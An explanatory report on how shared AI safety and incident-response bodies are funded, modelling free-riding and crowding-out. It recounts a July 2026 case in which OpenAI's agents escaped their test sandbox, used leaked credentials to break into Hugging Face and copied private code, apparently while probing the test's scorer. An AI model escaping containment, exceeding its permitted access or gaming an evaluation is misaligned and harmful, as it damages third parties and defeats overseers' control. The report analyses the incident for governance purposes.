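# Free-riding and voluntary contributions to shared AI safety and incident-response bodies

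## What shared AI safety bodies do and why paying for them is a problem

Shared AI safety bodies are organisations that serve more than one company or country by testing advanced AI models, passing on warnings about their weaknesses, or helping to contain the damage when a model causes harm. They include industry associations, government institutes and independent research groups. All of them need money and skilled staff, and most also need computing power and access to models, which only the developers can grant. Much of this comes as voluntary contributions, which can also include data and which the giver is free to withhold. The alternative is an assessed contribution, a payment that members owe under an agreed formula, like the dues that states pay to the United Nations.

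When funding is voluntary, a company or government that benefits from a shared service may pay less than its benefit would justify, or nothing, because it expects others to keep the service going. Economists call this free-riding. Frontier developers, the companies that train some of the most capable AI models, are strongly tempted to free-ride because they compete with one another, and a developer that pays for common protection also protects its rivals. How much free-riding harms a shared body depends on the service it provides.

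### Testing, warning and response

Testing involves devising a method and applying it to a particular model. The method consists of a set of tasks, a way of running them and a rule for scoring the results. Applying it takes staff time, computing power and the developer's cooperation. Developers do much of this work themselves, but an independent tester adds the judgement of someone who does not sell the model.

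The other services are easy to confuse, but a workshop held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in May 2026 distinguished between them. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from that workshop, describes information sharing as a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society to prevent harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, runs such an exchange. Its members tell one another about flaws in models (such as jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model past its safeguards), attempts to steal or tamper with models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

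Incident reporting means telling a designated body that an AI system has caused or nearly caused harm. The NIST slides describe reporting as one-way, usually from a company to an authority, after the event and within a set period. Incident response means containing, investigating and repairing the harm once someone knows of it. It happens in real time and involves the affected parties. A government can create a reporting duty by passing a law, but a response needs people who are ready to start work. The slides warn policymakers not to treat a reporting mandate as a substitute for the capacity to respond.

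The United States was still planning its AI incident-response capacity in the spring of 2026. Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, noted that the federal AI Action Plan had told NIST to work with industry on standards, practices and equipment for response teams. They proposed two categories of incident, one in which an attacker compromises an AI system and one in which the use or malfunction of an AI system harms someone else. An event two months later fit this division awkwardly.

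### The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for many developers. In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into its systems. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws, and had disabled some of their safeguards for the test. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents escaped their test environment through a flaw in Artifactory, a commercial product that supplies software packages, and found Hugging Face users' credentials on the open internet. Between July 11 and July 13, they ran their own code on Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. The incident was both a malfunction of OpenAI's models and a cyberattack on Hugging Face.

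No one at OpenAI directed the attack, and the company says the agents' actions were unintended. But the models and the test were OpenAI's, and OpenAI decided to lift the safeguards.

The harm fell mainly on Hugging Face. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, describes staff working around the clock to close the flaws, rebuild the compromised machines and replace credentials. The company also brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It did not say how much this cost. Others suffered smaller intrusions. In a public statement that it updated during its review, OpenAI (2026) counted four accounts on four other services that its models had used during the incident.

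At first, neither company could see the whole event. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack, it did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On July 20, while following up an internal alert from the day before, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own investigation. The two companies connected this evidence between themselves. A standing information exchange might have helped them do so sooner, though that is conjecture.

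Hugging Face investigated the attack itself, but the commercial AI models it first tried refused to process the attack records because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. It switched to GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download and run, and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events on its own machines. OpenAI investigated with outside lawyers and the security firm CrowdStrike. Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach* reported that members of a US Senate subcommittee later wrote to OpenAI's chief executive for answers.

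The nearest thing to an independent inquiry came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked for their analysis. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms. Three researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises. METR took no payment from OpenAI, so other funds covered the researchers' time. It did accept free use of OpenAI's models, which it estimates was worth about $400,000. OpenAI also let the researchers run its models without the safeguards that had blocked some of their work.

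OpenAI set the dates the inquiry covered. The inquiry's terms excluded earlier incidents in training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the quality of OpenAI's internal investigation. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published text, though METR says that, except where it noted otherwise, no redaction removed anything important to its conclusions. METR also depends on good relations with developers, and its staff worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. METR says this affected judgement calls in the drafting but that it stands by its findings.

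The inquiry was still useful. OpenAI first said that its models had broken in to obtain test solutions. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, which is a different fault for a developer to correct.

As far as the published reports show, Hugging Face covered the cost of its own emergency, OpenAI hired its own advisers and donated computing power to its outside reviewers, and METR found its own funding for the review. None of the reports mentions a payment from a common fund. The Decoder reported that in the week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, before the review appeared, METR called for companies to log such incidents systematically and for independent researchers to investigate the worst ones, or at least review the investigations. It is less clear who would pay for this work if it became routine.

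### Which services can exclude those who do not pay

How hard a service is to fund depends on whether the provider can exclude those who do not pay and whether one party's use leaves less for others. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues at Oxford, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and other institutions, uses these two properties to distinguish four kinds of good. Everyone can use a public good once it exists, and one party's use does not reduce it; the paper's example is a stable climate. A club good, such as a satellite network, also serves many users at once, but its provider can exclude those who do not pay. Fish in the open ocean are a common good, because nobody can easily keep others away and each catch leaves fewer fish. An oil reserve is a private good, because its owner can exclude others and use depletes it.

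Shared AI safety services spread across this scheme, and the same organisation may supply several types.

| Service | Can the provider shut out non-payers? | Does one party's use leave less for others? | Nearest type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published test methods and findings | No | No | Public good |
| Independent testing of one developer's model | Yes | Yes, in staff time and computing power | Private good |
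| Members-only alerts | Yes | No | Club good |
| A response team on call, in quiet times | Yes | Hardly | Club good |
| The same team's hours in a crisis | Yes | Yes | Private good |

A published test method is close to a textbook public good. Once it is on the internet, any developer can run it, and one developer's use takes nothing from another's. The author could charge for it, but that would keep it from some of the developers whose models most need testing. Members-only alerts are easier to finance, because a company that stops paying stops receiving them. But the exclusion is only partial, because when a member repairs a flaw after an alert, its customers and neighbours are safer even if they aren't members.

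Response teams are the hardest case. Their procedures can be public, and Blomquist and colleagues give incident response protocols as an example of something that others can adopt without making it less effective. But they add that the expertise needed to carry out such practices may be rivalrous (one party's use leaves less for others) and, for a time, excludable.

Suppose a team has twelve responders and a serious incident occupies eight of them. The team can promise help to fifty members as long as incidents come one at a time. But if a single flaw strikes five members in the same week, they need forty responders. Incidents may well cluster like this because many companies run the same software. The flaws that OpenAI's agents exploited were in a JFrog product with other users, and OpenAI had to work with JFrog on repairs. Expertise is also limited. METR's three researchers had so much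 material that they left most of the reading to AI agents, which made errors that went unnoticed for some time.

Turning away callers who have not paid is a limited solution to a response team's funding problem, because refusing to help can leave the team's own members exposed. When a non-payer's model is attacking other companies' systems, the paying members want it stopped as much as anyone. The team can withhold its hours from non-payers, but it is much harder to exclude them from the safety that results from containing an incident. A developer that understands this has a reason not to join and to rely on the team coming anyway.

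### The case for calling AI safety a global public good

Blomquist and colleagues extend this reasoning from particular services to AI safety as a whole. A developer bears the full cost of a safety measure, while much of the benefit goes to people who paid nothing, many of them in other countries. Developers and governments therefore have a reason to invest less in safety than would be best for all of them together. Rivalry between states worsens the problem, because a government may fear that a competitor will spend less on safety and use the savings to gain a military or economic advantage. The later section on predicting what each party will give formalizes this argument.

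Whom a fundraiser should ask depends on how separate efforts combine, and Blomquist and colleagues distinguish three ways. Some tasks need contributions from nearly everyone, such as agreeing on common standards for safety assessment, because developers could otherwise move to places with looser rules. Other tasks, like disease surveillance, are only as good as the weakest participant. For AI, this means the money has to reach the places least able to monitor AI systems. A technical breakthrough needs to happen only once, so it may make sense to concentrate resources on a few strong teams. Blomquist and colleagues also discuss the economist Mancur Olson's idea of a privileged group, an actor or set of actors with enough resources and enough to gain that it will provide a public good whatever others do. A large developer or state might pay for part of AI safety for that reason alone.

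The same paper sets out several real objections to the label. Research that makes models safer can also make them more capable, so governments may refuse to share it with rivals. This objection is weaker for incident response, which the paper lists with monitoring tools and testing protocols among the kinds of safety work that can be clearly separated from capability research. Companies may invest less if everyone expects them to give away what they learn. Poorer countries may object to equal duties for a risk that a few rich ones create, an objection familiar from climate negotiations.

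The most serious qualification is that if AI safety is everyone's responsibility, the developers and states that create most of the risk can present their own duty as a share of a common one. Blomquist and colleagues accept that framing AI safety as a public good could weaken the moral claim on those actors in particular, and they recommend clear lines of responsibility at each level of governance.

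Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signals before the incident. By OpenAI's own account, an alert on June 27 led its staff to agents that were using Artifactory to pass messages and move around the network, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. Cyber evaluations paused after a more serious compromise in early July and resumed on July 7, a day before the escape began. Mondaq's *When AI Becomes The Hacker*, a legal commentary, cites the economist Alex Tabarrok's description of this case as a classic externality, a cost that one party's decisions impose on others. The usual remedy is to make the party that causes the cost pay for it, whereas a collection among bystanders would charge parties that didn't cause it.

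Public reactions to the incident divided along this line. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for full records of the agents' activity and $100 million of computing power. *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (Jacobs, 2026) reported that the computing power was for developers and researchers to build new security tools, and that Delangue wanted the field to treat the breach as a shared problem. According to *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI had agreed to neither request by July 27, though it did give Hugging Face's security staff access to its models for defensive work. The advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology instead sued OpenAI in California in September. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the group accuses OpenAI of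 pushing the harms of its decisions onto others and wants a court order against the practices that led to the breach.

Delangue's request combines two kinds of payment that a fundraiser should keep separate. One is compensation for a particular harm, which the party that caused it owes whether or not anyone else contributes. The other is funding for tools and trained people, which has to be provided before the next incident, when there is not yet anyone to hold responsible. Hugging Face spent days rebuilding its systems before anyone knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible, and liability was still legally unsettled in late September. A shared body can pay for the first days of a response while the cause is unknown, but it should keep the right to recover the money from whoever caused the harm.

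## What developers and governments contribute now

Developers and governments pool some money for AI safety. Most of it funds research grants, and a little funds an industry association. None of it pays for people who would take charge in the first days of an incident. The White House Accord, the most prominent promise of 2026, commits each company to spend on its own controls and auditor.

### The AI Safety Fund

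Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI created the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 to pay independent researchers at universities, research institutes and start-ups. Four philanthropic donors also contributed: the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The partners put the initial sum at over $10 million and expected more contributions from others, according to the founding announcement reproduced in AI Singapore's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2024).

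The Frontier Model Forum, which now manages the fund, names the donors in its reports but doesn't say how much each gave. The four developers could have paid most of the $10 million or only a small part of it. This makes fundraising harder, because a fifth company will probably want to know what the first four paid.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists two rounds of grants. The first gave $4 million to 12 recipients, and the second, in November 2025, gave more than $5.2 million to 11. The two rounds total about $9.2 million, but the executive director's letter in the same report gives the amount allocated as more than $10 million, and the Forum does not explain the difference.

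Probably no one has paid into the fund again. The annual report's higher figure of $12 million could reflect a later gift, but it could also reflect interest or the founders' rounding down in 2023. The donors named in 2025 are the same as in 2023, except that Schmidt's organisation, Schmidt Sciences, appears in his place. Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum in May 2024 but are not on the list. The Forum's *Publications* page, which lists its news since 2023, includes no further payment. A donor could have given quietly, but the Forum had good reason to announce any gift that might encourage others. It plans to use the remaining money for narrowly defined research projects, so the fund looks like a one-time collection that the Forum is spending down.

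The AI Safety Fund chose 11 grantees from over 100 proposals in its second round, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. This suggests that the fund could have used more money, although it does not show how many of the other proposals deserved a grant. The call for proposals went out in late 2024, about a year before the awards, while the Meridian Institute still managed the fund. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum took over the fund.

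The grants have paid for shared resources such as the Virology Capabilities Test, built by the biosecurity group SecureBio. Its 322 questions measure whether a model can help someone solve practical problems in virus research. Safety teams, regulators and academic researchers have access to it. But a research grant pays for a project that ends, while a response service has to pay its staff every year, even in years without a serious incident.

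### The Frontier Model Forum's dues and information exchange

The Forum pays its own running costs from membership dues. According to its tax return, republished on the website Siviq, the Forum took in $2 million in dues in its first year (July 2023 to June 2024) and spent just over $1 million, including about $402,000 on pay and $202,000 on legal fees. It made no grants from this money. The annual report gives revenue of $3 million for the 2025 financial year, by which time the Forum had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. That averages $500,000 per member, though neither document shows what each one paid.

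These dues fall between a voluntary and an assessed contribution. No company has to join the Frontier Model Forum, but the criteria on its *Membership* page require any company that does to commit to at least three years of financial support. The company must also show that it can build or deploy frontier models and has processes for assessing their safety. A three-year commitment is more useful to a small organisation than a one-off payment of the same amount, because it allows the organisation to hire permanent staff.

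Members of the Frontier Model Forum contribute information as well as money, under a voluntary agreement that they signed in March 2025. All six members are parties to it, the Forum's executive director told a US House subcommittee (Meserole, 2026). Members have shared material including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, according to the Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026.

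The agreement lets a member use this material to improve its safeguards, tests or incident-response plans, but only for safety and security, according to the Forum's issue brief of May 2026. Without this limit, a developer that revealed a weakness in its own model might help a rival build a better product.

The exchange is still limited to its members. In February 2026 the Forum intended to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers, but in May it still described sharing only among the six. Hugging Face and xAI are not members. Companies outside the exchange depend on a member choosing to warn them.

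Legal uncertainty also discourages contributions. Meserole told the subcommittee that companies need clear guidance on what they can share under antitrust and export-control law. They also need to know when a government agency might have to publish information they gave it voluntarily. Such guidance would cost a government little and could make every member more willing to contribute.

Some of what members contribute is available to everyone. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* presents a method for rating jailbreaks that could assist cyberattacks, which security experts from the member companies helped to write. The method scores each jailbreak on how much capability it unlocks, how wide a range of tasks that capability covers, how easily an attacker could use the jailbreak and how easily someone could discover it. Developers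 can use the scores to fix the most dangerous flaws first. The companies contributed their experts' time, which does not appear in the Forum's revenue.

### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

Meserole advised policymakers to strengthen existing channels for sharing information before creating new ones. Two months later, on August 4, 2026, a different group of companies proposed a new channel, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) introduced a draft plan for the exchange and asked for public comment.

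SAFE would take confidential reports of AI security incidents and near misses, notify the organisations affected, look for recurring failures, and publish advice. It might also publish tests and rules for detecting attacks. The Linux Foundation compares it to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which NASA collects voluntary reports so that the industry can learn from them. The drafters want neutral governance so that no single vendor controls the findings.

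The proposal comes from the Open Secure AI Alliance, which had more than 120 member organisations by August, according to NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*. Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat helped draft it. None of the Forum's six members is named as a drafter, although Amazon joined the Alliance on the day of the announcement. This is a weakness for a reporting system, because the developers of the most capable models are likely to have many of the incidents others need to learn from.

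The Linux Foundation's announcement gives no closing date for comments, no starting date for the service and no budget. SAFE would operate within existing legal, contractual and regulatory obligations, so a company that reported an incident in confidence could still face lawsuits and penalties over it. Protecting companies that report would take a new law or a commitment from regulators. In its issue brief, the Forum argues that information sharing quickly loses its value when participants fear penalties, liability or a competitive disadvantage. This fear is reasonable, since OpenAI faced a lawsuit within about two months of the Hugging Face attack.

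So far, the Alliance's members have mainly contributed software. NVIDIA lists its tools for restricting what agents can do, Microsoft's tools for finding weaknesses in AI systems, and parts of a system that Uber runs to detect threats from agents. Once a company has built such a tool for itself, releasing it may cost little, and anyone can benefit. But the company decides what to build and release, and a shared body cannot use donated software to pay someone to answer incident reports at night.

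### Government institutes and independent evaluators

The UK's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, set up and runs the largest of the pools, the Alignment Project. The project funds research into making AI systems act as people intend. It had more than £27 million by February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the department's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Its first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries. Other backers include Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research and the Australian AI Safety Institute, according to Republic World's *OpenAI, Microsoft Join UK-led Global Coalition To Safeguard AI Development* (2026). The UK institute also gives researchers access to computing power and advice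 from its scientists.

OpenAI's payment of about $7.5 million makes up roughly a fifth of this pool and is more than half the size of the whole AI Safety Fund, which had eight donors. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reported that the money will support more projects under the institute's existing selection process, which OpenAI says it does not influence. The donor does not have to design a grant programme, and the researchers' work is more credible if their funder did not choose them.

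In the United States, developers contribute information to the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Meserole told Congress that many developers have voluntary arrangements with federal bodies, including the Center. The government has also begun work on incident reporting. Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that coordinates federal AI policy, assigned this work to Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, in October 2026.

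Philanthropy supports at least one of the two outside groups that examined the Hugging Face attack. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant and is funded by Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation. The grant is three times the size of the AI Safety Fund. METR, the other group, accepted free use of OpenAI's models but no money.

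Philanthropic funding lets an evaluator avoid taking money from the company it is examining, but its income may still depend on the industry's success. Stan reported that the next wave of philanthropic money for AI safety won't arrive until AI companies go public. If those share sales disappointed investors, donors who own the shares would have less to give, and evaluators could lose income for reasons unrelated to the quality of their work.

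Reuters' *Factbox-Anthropic's public benefit fund and how it compares* (2026) reported in October that Anthropic would also commit 5% of its stock to a new public benefit fund. The announcement came during a debate about how to distribute the wealth that AI creates. Shared safety bodies can't count on this money unless Anthropic says they are eligible for it.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Only four of the signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) belong to the Frontier Model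 Forum.

In *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring reports that each signatory agreed to monitor its models during training and use, empower an internal team to check that the monitoring works, and engage an independent external auditor. A committee of the signatory's board will receive reports from both the team and the auditor. These measures could prevent incidents, which would make other companies safer too. But each signatory pays for its own measures, and the accord creates no common fund.

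Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out that the Accord neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies a single method of testing. Six companies could therefore hire six auditors who measure different things, and readers might be unable to tell from the findings which company had the best controls. In the terms of the previous section, each company is buying something close to a private good.

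In the collective part of the Accord, the companies promise to meet regularly and establish standards. If they publish those standards, other developers can use them for free. But Crowell & Moring warn that the meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development. A company that wants to contribute more to shared standards therefore needs legal advice first, as do members of the Forum's information exchange.

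Administration officials met the signatories again on December 3, 2026, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI. Under the White House's statement, as reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company has until December 31 to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place. By January 31, 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards and will aim to have a board committee meet to review their compliance. None of the commitments CNA reported is a payment to a shared body.

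Companies asked for money will probably cite the cost of controls and audits. That spending reduces the chance of an incident but does not fund help once one has begun. Later sections consider two more collective arrangements, the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI and the proposed AI Assessment Fund.

### How much this is for the companies that pay

The contributions differ in form and period, so adding them into one total would be misleading.

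| Body or arrangement | Who pays or gives | Amount | Period | Form | Pooled, or spent by the giver on itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and four philanthropic donors | $10–12 million | Since October 2023 | Money for research grants | Pooled |
| Frontier Model Forum dues | Member companies, now six | $2 million, then $3 million | 2024 and 2025 financial years | Money for running costs | Pooled |
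| Forum information exchange | The same six companies | No published value | Since March 2025 | Information and staff time | Pooled, for members only |
| Alignment Project | OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and other companies, public bodies and philanthropies | Over £27 million | Total at February 2026 | Money, computing power and advice | Pooled |
| Shared AI Findings Exchange | Members of the Open Secure AI Alliance | No budget announced | Proposed August 2026 | Staff time for drafting | Would pool incident reports |
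| Redwood Research | Coefficient Giving | $36 million | Reported September 2026 | Money | Given to one evaluator |
| METR's review of the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI | About $400,000 | Summer 2026 | Free use of models | Given to one evaluator |
| White House Accord | Six signatory companies | No published value | First deadlines December 2026 and January 2027 | Controls, staff and auditors | Spent by each company on itself |

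The pooled sums are small compared with the budgets of the largest developers. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported about $52.5 billion of capital spending for 2024, or roughly $6 million an hour. At that rate, it would spend an amount equal to the Forum's revenue for the 2025 financial year in half an hour, the AI Safety Fund in two hours, and the Alignment Project, which Business Today valued at $34 million, in less than six hours.

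This comparison shows that a company like Alphabet could easily pay more, but not how much a shared body needs. A response team's costs depend on its staff and the incidents it handles. If a good team cost $20 million a year, it would need that sum whether developers spent $50 billion on data centres or $500 billion. A request based on a staffing plan is therefore more persuasive than one based on a percentage of the donor's revenue. The comparison is also unfair to smaller developers, which may rely just as much on a shared service but have far less money to spare.

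The ratio also omits much of what developers already do. They employ their own safety researchers, and when they publish a test, a method or an honest account of a failure, others can use it as freely as work funded by a pooled grant. The Forum's method for rating jailbreaks depended on experts the member companies already employed. Unpublished work can make a developer's products safer for customers and bystanders, but it does not help other developers repair their models. When a company offers its internal safety budget as its contribution, a fundraiser can ask which results it has published and whether anyone outside the company has been able to use them.

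## Predicting what each party will give

A developer that could easily afford to support a shared body may still refuse. Economists predict voluntary contributions by estimating how much a party itself benefits from each additional dollar it contributes. If that benefit is less than a dollar, the party has a financial reason to keep the money, however rich it is.

### Five actors and one response service

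Five actors, A to E, each decide how much to give every year to a shared incident-response service. They could be developers, governments or companies that host models. The service deals with any serious incident, so all five benefit whether or not they pay. Each has a stake, a number that measures how much it values the service. If G is the total spent on the service, in millions of dollars a year, each actor's net benefit is

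stake × ln G − its own payment.

The model uses the natural logarithm, ln, which rises quickly at first and then more slowly, because the first few responders matter more than the fiftieth. Each doubling of G adds the same benefit, about 0.69 times the stake. A has a stake of 40, so it gains about $28 million when spending rises from $20 million to $40 million, and would pay for that $20 million increase by itself. It would not pay for the next doubling, to $80 million, because that costs $40 million and brings A the same $28 million gain.

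The value to an actor of one more dollar of spending is its stake divided by G, and the actor stops paying when that value falls to 1. A's stake is 40, so A stops when G reaches 40. At that total, nobody else has a reason to add anything.

| Actor | Stake | Payment when each decides separately ($ million) | Value to the actor of one more dollar when G is 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 40 | $1.00 |
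| B | 25 | 0 | $0.625 |
| C | 15 | 0 | $0.375 |
| D | 10 | 0 | $0.25 |
| E | 10 | 0 | $0.25 |
| All five | 100 | 40 | $2.50 |

This outcome is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which no actor can do better by changing only its own payment. If B offered $5 million, A would cut its payment to $35 million, and B would then withdraw its money because each dollar it pays brings it only 62.5 cents of benefit.

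The best total for the group is much higher, at $100 million. An extra dollar helps all five, so its combined value to them is the sum of their stakes divided by G, or 100/G. The group gains from more spending until this value falls to one dollar, when G is 100. Raising the total from $40 million to $100 million would cost $60 million and produce about $92 million of benefit. Together, the five would be about $32 million a year better off if they could agree on shares that each would accept.

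In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian shows that, with payoffs of this kind, the actor with the highest ratio of benefit to cost pays for everything and the others free-ride. Costs differ between contributors. If D could supply a dollar's worth of computing power for 20 cents, it would keep giving until 10/G fell to 0.20, at a total of 50. D would then replace A as the sole contributor, if the service could use computing power in place of money.

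The example also assumes that everyone decides at the same time. Varian shows that the total can fall if one actor commits first. If A could bind itself not to pay, B would fund the service at $25 million, the amount it would choose alone. The service would be smaller, but A would be about $21 million better off than when it paid $40 million itself. A public refusal by the party with the most to gain may therefore be a tactic to get others to pay.

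The formula sets the loss from an unfunded service so high that somebody always pays, but real actors sometimes let a service close.

### When one party's money replaces another's

Suppose a philanthropist gives the service $30 million. A still wants total spending of $40 million, so it cuts its own payment to $10 million and G stays at 40. This is crowding-out, in which one party gives less because another has given more. Here it is complete, since the grant saves A $30 million and buys no extra protection. A grant of $60 million would raise the total by only $20 million, because A would stop paying.

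Warr (1983), in *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution of Income*, proved a related result for contributors with different incomes and tastes. For example, suppose one company gives $6 million to a service and another gives $4 million. If a government then takes $2 million from the first company and gives it to the second, in Warr's model the first cuts its gift to $4 million and the second raises its gift to $6 million. The total is still $10 million, and each company has as much left for its other purposes as before.

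This is because, as Warr shows, the amount a contributor spends on itself at given prices depends only on the total supply of the public good. Adding up all the contributors' budgets therefore gives an equation for the total supply that depends on their combined income, regardless of how it is distributed. Moving money between them can't change that total.

Economists call this the neutrality result. *On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) extends it and shows that a large enough redistribution changes the total because it changes who contributes. *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian* (Faias, Moreno-García and Myles, 2019) sets out the conditions for neutrality. The transfer must be among parties that already contribute, and all of them must still contribute afterward. Warr's proof also requires a single public good and contributors who care about their own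 gifts only because those gifts add to the total.

The same logic applies if a government taxes the contributors and spends the revenue on the service. They treat the tax as part of their contribution and reduce the voluntary part by the same amount. Money from outside the group, by contrast, makes the contributors better off, so in the general model they would normally keep some of the gain and leave the rest in the service. A cuts its payment by the full $30 million only because, in the running example, an actor's wealth doesn't affect how much it values the service.

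AI safety bodies meet these conditions poorly. Developers can support several bodies with different purposes, many potential contributors now give nothing, and the cost of a contribution varies. For example, OpenAI gave METR free use of its models, which probably cost OpenAI less than METR estimated it was worth.

### How complete crowding-out is in practice

Evidence from charities does not support complete crowding-out as a general rule. *Government support and charitable donations*, a meta-analysis, found a negative correlation between government support and private donations in only about two-thirds of earlier estimates. Even a negative correlation does not show complete crowding-out, since donations that fell by ten cents for every dollar of government support would also produce one.

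Laboratory results fit the theory more closely. IZA World of Labor's *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations?* reports experiments in which tax-financed contributions largely displaced participants' voluntary ones. *Income Redistribution and Public Good Provision* describes a direct test of Warr's result, in which experimenters unexpectedly moved income between members of a group. The group's total contribution did not change, as Warr predicted, but individuals adjusted their gifts by less than the theory predicted.

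Part of the difference may come from what people know. Participants in a laboratory can see the tax and what it pays for, while many donors to a charity don't know how much it receives from the government and so can't respond to it. The explanation is still unsettled. In *Crowding-out or crowding-in*, de Wit, Bekkers and Wiepking compare four theories of how government money affects donations and conclude that none adequately explains why the findings vary so much.

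Donors' motives matter too. NBER's *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?* points out that complete crowding-out requires donors who don't care whether they give voluntarily or through taxes. *On the Voluntary and Involuntary Provision of Public Goods* (1986) argues that the assumption that people care only about the total provided has untenable implications.

Suppose that, in the running example, A also gains goodwill from its own payment, worth 5 times the natural logarithm of that payment. Without a grant, A now gives $45 million. If the philanthropist gives $30 million, A cuts its payment to about $22 million, and the total rises to $52 million. Other people's money protects A but doesn't earn it goodwill, so each dollar of the grant displaces only about 77 cents of A's money. The multiplier of 5 is invented, and a larger one would reduce the crowding-out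 further.

None of these studies is about companies paying for a shared safety body. A few large developers could respond more like A than like the donors to a charity, because they have finance staff and can find out who else is paying. But OpenAI gave money to the Alignment Project even though the UK government could have funded it alone. If government funding had completely crowded out private giving, OpenAI would have had no reason to give. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it would have given more to a project without government money.

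### Group size and the burden on the largest member

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups find it especially hard to provide themselves with public goods. Each member receives only a small part of the benefit from its own contribution, and no member's contribution decides the outcome. If the total stake of 100 in the running example were split equally between two actors who chose separately, they would fund a service of $50 million. If it were split equally among a hundred, each would stop paying once the total reached $1 million. The best total would be $100 million in both cases.

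Spending falls here because the stakes are divided into smaller pieces. Adding members does not lower it if the existing members keep their stakes. If ten more actors joined A to E, each with a stake of 5, A would still pay $40 million and nobody would pay more, but the best total would rise to $150 million. Varian finds the same pattern for identical actors. As their number grows, the amount they provide stays constant while the amount they ought to provide increases. A body that recruits many small beneficiaries can therefore widen the gap between what it has and what its members need.

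Olson's argument is weaker for contributions whose burden grows faster than their size. A company may barely notice lending one engineer for a month, but lending ten could leave its security team unable to work. If the burden of a contribution rose with the square of its size, all five actors would contribute, in proportion to their stakes. Requests for a few staff from each of many companies may therefore succeed where requests for money don't.

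In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) applied this reasoning to states. They concluded that an alliance will receive too few resources and that its larger members will pay more than their proportional share, and supported both claims with data from NATO and the United Nations. A is an extreme case in the running example, since it has 40% of the stakes and pays the whole cost. Zeckhauser later recalled that the help the United States was getting from its allies matched what the theory predicted. He added that Saudi Arabia, the biggest producer in the oil exporters' group OPEC, had the same problem when members needed to cut production.

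The largest member here means the one with the largest stake, which may not be the richest. A developer with a huge budget but few customers could lose less from an incident than a smaller company whose models run in hospitals. A government might have a larger stake than either if it counts the harm to everyone in the country. A fundraiser who ranks potential contributors by revenue could easily mistake a high-revenue company for the member with the largest stake.

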